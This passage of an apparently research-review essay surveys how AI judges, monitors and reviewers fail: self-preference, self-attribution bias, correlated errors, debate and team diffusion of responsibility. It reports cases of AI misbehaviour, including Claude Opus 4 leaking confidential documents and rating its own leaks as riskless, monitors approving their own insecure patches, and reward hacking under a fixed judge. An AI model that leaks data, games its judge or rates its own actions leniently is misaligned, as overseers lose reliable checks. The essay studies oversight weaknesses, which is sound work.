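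With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6 per cent for Mistral-7B students and 27.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B students. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, perhaps because those two judges favour similar outputs. The table shows how the score for the Mistral students changed when the judge was less closely related to the teacher.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Score |
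|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

When asked whether a text came from their student, the judges were right 41 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, so recognition cannot fully explain this kind of bias. A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which shows that the students' texts carried traces of their teachers. The judges apparently responded to those traces without being able to identify the source.

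### What reduces the bias

Chae and colleagues found that labels affected judges, so removing "your own" from a judge's prompt is an easy first step. It is not enough, because Ansari's judges favoured their own outputs without labels.

Paraphrasing goes further by disguising the writing, but the evidence that it reduces bias is mixed. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic features but keep the meaning. The score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, and from 18.8 to 14.6 for the Llama and Gemini students. In another test, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a model related to GPT-4. In that test, the measure of bias rose slightly after paraphrasing, from 17.8 to 18.7.

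The first score falls whenever the two teachers agree more, even on wrong answers. The second counts mistakes relative to human judgement, which matters more in practice. On that measure, the best remedy was to estimate the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and subtract it, which reduced the score to 7.3. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6.

Other studies also give little support for using reasoning to reduce self-preference. Using the substitution test, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. In Yang's tests, reasoning also sometimes increased the bias slightly.

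Yang and colleagues had more success when the judge chose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won a majority of the five choices was the winner. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 per cent in four of the most biased models. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9 per cent, so the average reduction for the other three must have been less than 20 per cent.

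A panel of judges dilutes each member's bias. If five judges each give their own model 5 points too many, averaging their scores cuts each bonus to 1 point. But a model with no judge on the panel gets no bonus, so the panel still favours its members. In Pombal's tests, the majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and less biased, though some bias remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

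Koyama and colleagues combined five judges into a panel, weighting their scores to match human ratings of captions. InternVL2.5-8B had rated its own captions 3.03 standard deviations above its average rating from all the judges, and the panel reduced this gap to 0.34. The panel overcorrected for LLaVA-OneVision, moving it from 1.83 above average to 0.90 below. The panel's scores agreed with people's about as well as GPT-4o's did on one set of captions and slightly less well on another.

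The make-up of a panel of model judges can determine the winner. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise results, compared with those from a panel that gave each model family equal weight.

### When verdicts become training data

A biased verdict does more lasting damage when developers train a model on it. In a common method, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a judge picks one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

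Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, each half the time, and a judge comparing one answer in each style picks the first style 55 per cent of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the first style by 55/45, its share will grow from 50 to 88 per cent in ten rounds. The same judge's scores will rise throughout, which will look like progress even though the answers have not improved.

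This can happen with any judge whose preference stays fixed. The preference may keep growing if the judge is a copy of the model in training and developers update both after each round. As the model writes more in the first style, that style becomes more predictable to it, and the updated judge may then pick it in more than 55 per cent of pairs.

Li and colleagues tested the first step of this process. They trained Mistral-7B on text written by people, then on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers. The bias score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for students trained on the teachers' own answers. A full answer gives the student hundreds of tokens of its teacher's style to imitate, while a choice shows only which of two texts the judge prefers. Showing the model four of a teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, produced no bias in the teacher's favour.

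The 5.2 per cent comes from a single round with judges that never changed, so it does not measure how the bias would grow over time. Chae and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly revises its own answers, a similar loop but without training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but they did not test this. A direct test would update the model and its judge together over several rounds, and have people or an unrelated judge score every version.

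## Can AI systems reliably check their own and one another's work?

Language models now write more code than people can read closely, so companies have other models check it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's code output per engineer grew by 200 per cent in a year, and only 16 per cent of proposed changes received substantive review comments. That share rose to 54 per cent once models reviewed nearly every change. A person still has to approve each change. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 the same system was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

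Developers also use models to approve or refuse other agents' actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests in the user's place. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times, so the user had three requests to consider instead of 720. In invented cases where an overeager agent was about to do something harmful, such as weakening security settings, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the actions.

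When AI systems check work, they can fail because a model judges its own work too leniently, or because several models miss the same fault. Presenting the work to the model differently can solve only the first problem. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer use the same underlying model, so the reviews could have both problems.

### Rating an action as one's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same action in different conversations. They give the number of models as ten but name eleven, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The researchers used three formats:

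- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Next turn:** the action is in the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same action more favourably in either of the last two formats than in a fresh context. Because the action stays the same, a preference for a certain style can't explain the difference, though it might explain self-preference in a judge that compares different texts.

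In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers then ran tests on each patch to see whether it worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. The lower scores came mostly from higher ratings for faulty patches.

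Another test used code files with planted comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation presented the patches as the models' own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large drops like this were five to ten times as common as large increases.

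Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Where the text appears in the conversation evidently matters more than a statement about who wrote it, which fits the self-correction blind spot. But Khullar and colleagues varied the statement only in fresh contexts, so they didn't test whether a model would judge its previous reply more strictly if the user said that someone else had written it.

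Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its bias either, although Tsui had found little or no blind spot in reasoning models.

### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers usually test a monitor, a model that checks actions, on a stored set of examples. They can put these examples in the model's side of the conversation to match the format of real use, but the model did not write them. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when the model judges examples it wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 whether or not they were presented as its own, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that the format was harmless.

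The same test would also lead the developer to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the monitor blocks any patch rated below 6, and the faulty patches in the stored set mostly get 4 or 5. If the model rates its own faulty patches two points higher, most of them will pass. The developer would notice this only by having the model generate new patches and rate them in the same conversation.

The bias can still appear in tests that use stored examples. In computer-use scenarios that the researchers wrote, such as handling scam emails, models rated some actions as less risky when the conversation presented those actions as the model's own. All these tests were short and simple, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work on a real task.

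### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of faults. Now suppose that they share a single verdict on half of the faults and judge the rest independently. Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent, but all three now miss

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

This is about fifty times as many. More reviewers of the same kind would hardly help, because even ten of them would all miss roughly the same 5 per cent.

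Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

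The observed agreement is the chance that the models give the same answer if each draws one from its own probabilities. Suppose two models give the right answer 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer 64 per cent of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, for a total of 65.3 per cent. If the two models actually agree 80 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models.

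Goel and colleagues found that among 130 open models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 per cent).

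Newer models also share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels of models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.5 in the three-reviewer example. The table gives each panel's effective number of independent voters.

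| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective independent voters | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Combining the three models from different companies helped little, as their vote was only about a point more accurate than the average member. They still formed the most accurate panel because each made relatively few mistakes, even though their shared errors limited how many the vote could correct. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the three.

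Similarity between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Voting cannot fix these failures, because none of the models gave the right answer. But 17 is a small number of problems, and if an official answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong. Labelling mistakes could also exaggerate the errors shared by Hossain's most accurate judges.

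Models also tend to make the same errors in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

OpenAI's code reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. This could be because the reviewer and Codex miss the same kinds of bugs, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find.

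### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Neither debater has to give way, unlike peers working towards a shared answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped each debater would expose flaws that the judge would otherwise miss. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

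Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with weak models judging stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had only a small advantage over consultancy in those tests when the judge could see all the relevant material. Debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Some of its advantage over consultancy may have come from making consultants defend wrong answers.

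Recent evidence that debate helps judges is stronger for humans than for weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while in a separate group it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. Guessing could explain part of the gain, because there were two options and people who just guessed again would have moved from 41 towards 50 per cent. With only about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than guessing.

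Among model judges, the same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell, from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend a position it considers wrong. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.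 Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

Debate may be more useful when developers train models on a judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and held up as training continued. Training on the official answers reached 77.3 per cent.

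When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and the judge sided with the critics on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for detailed objections.

### Who checks the whole system?

Agents that work as a team can also miss faults because none of them is responsible for checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both with the data provided, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

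Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a lower share of sepsis cases than those written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

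The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix those they found. Some treated a problem as another agent's job. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and 84 per cent of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

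That figure is probably less reliable than it seems, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to each program's performance when it labelled these behaviours in the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the performance information may still have influenced the labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the system as a whole. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

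It worked better for the manager to name a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with an ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. The specification alone raised the share by 15 points but did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making the coders more cautious. In consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead likewise brought teams of Opus 4.1 above the single-agent score on an ethics rubric.

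The two goals in the sepsis task conflict, so catching more cases meant spending more. The lead changed how teams balanced safety against cost, but did not necessarily make them better programmers. The study tested only Claude models, and teams that combine models from different developers may behave differently.

### Assessing the safeguards

The experiments on self-attribution bias give good reason to move an action into a new conversation before asking a model to rate it. The evidence that this helps a model find errors is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 programs and documents by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent and one in the original session 27.1, a difference that could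 be due to chance. A repeated review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7 per cent. Starting a new session takes little effort, so it is worthwhile even if the benefit is small.

Song also found that a fresh review by Claude and one by a model from another family, GPT-5.4, together caught 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A review by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than one by the original model. The records of Claude's reviews are also less complete than those of the other models' reviews.

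Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the choice of reviewer can make the final program worse. One model drafted a program for each of 116 contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft and wrote the final version without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
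| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the 18.1-point gain from Claude's review did not depend on using a different model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13. Claude working alone was also slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost. Developers should therefore choose a reviewer that is capable and rarely makes the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. A model from a different company may lack either quality, but developers can test for both on examples with trusted answers.

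Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Panels that voted without discussion reached 53.8 per cent. These figures are low because the researchers had instructed about half of the judges to hold false beliefs about the topic. Copies that held the right answer but were in the minority gave way more often than those with the wrong answer. Discussion barely changed accuracy among people, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

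Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Collecting verdicts before the discussion preserves a record of who disagreed, which one round of discussion can otherwise erase.

Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems in code, and raised fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole codebase and run programs. Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes. But the reviewer still decides what to run, and a model that has misunderstood the task may write a test that the faulty code passes.
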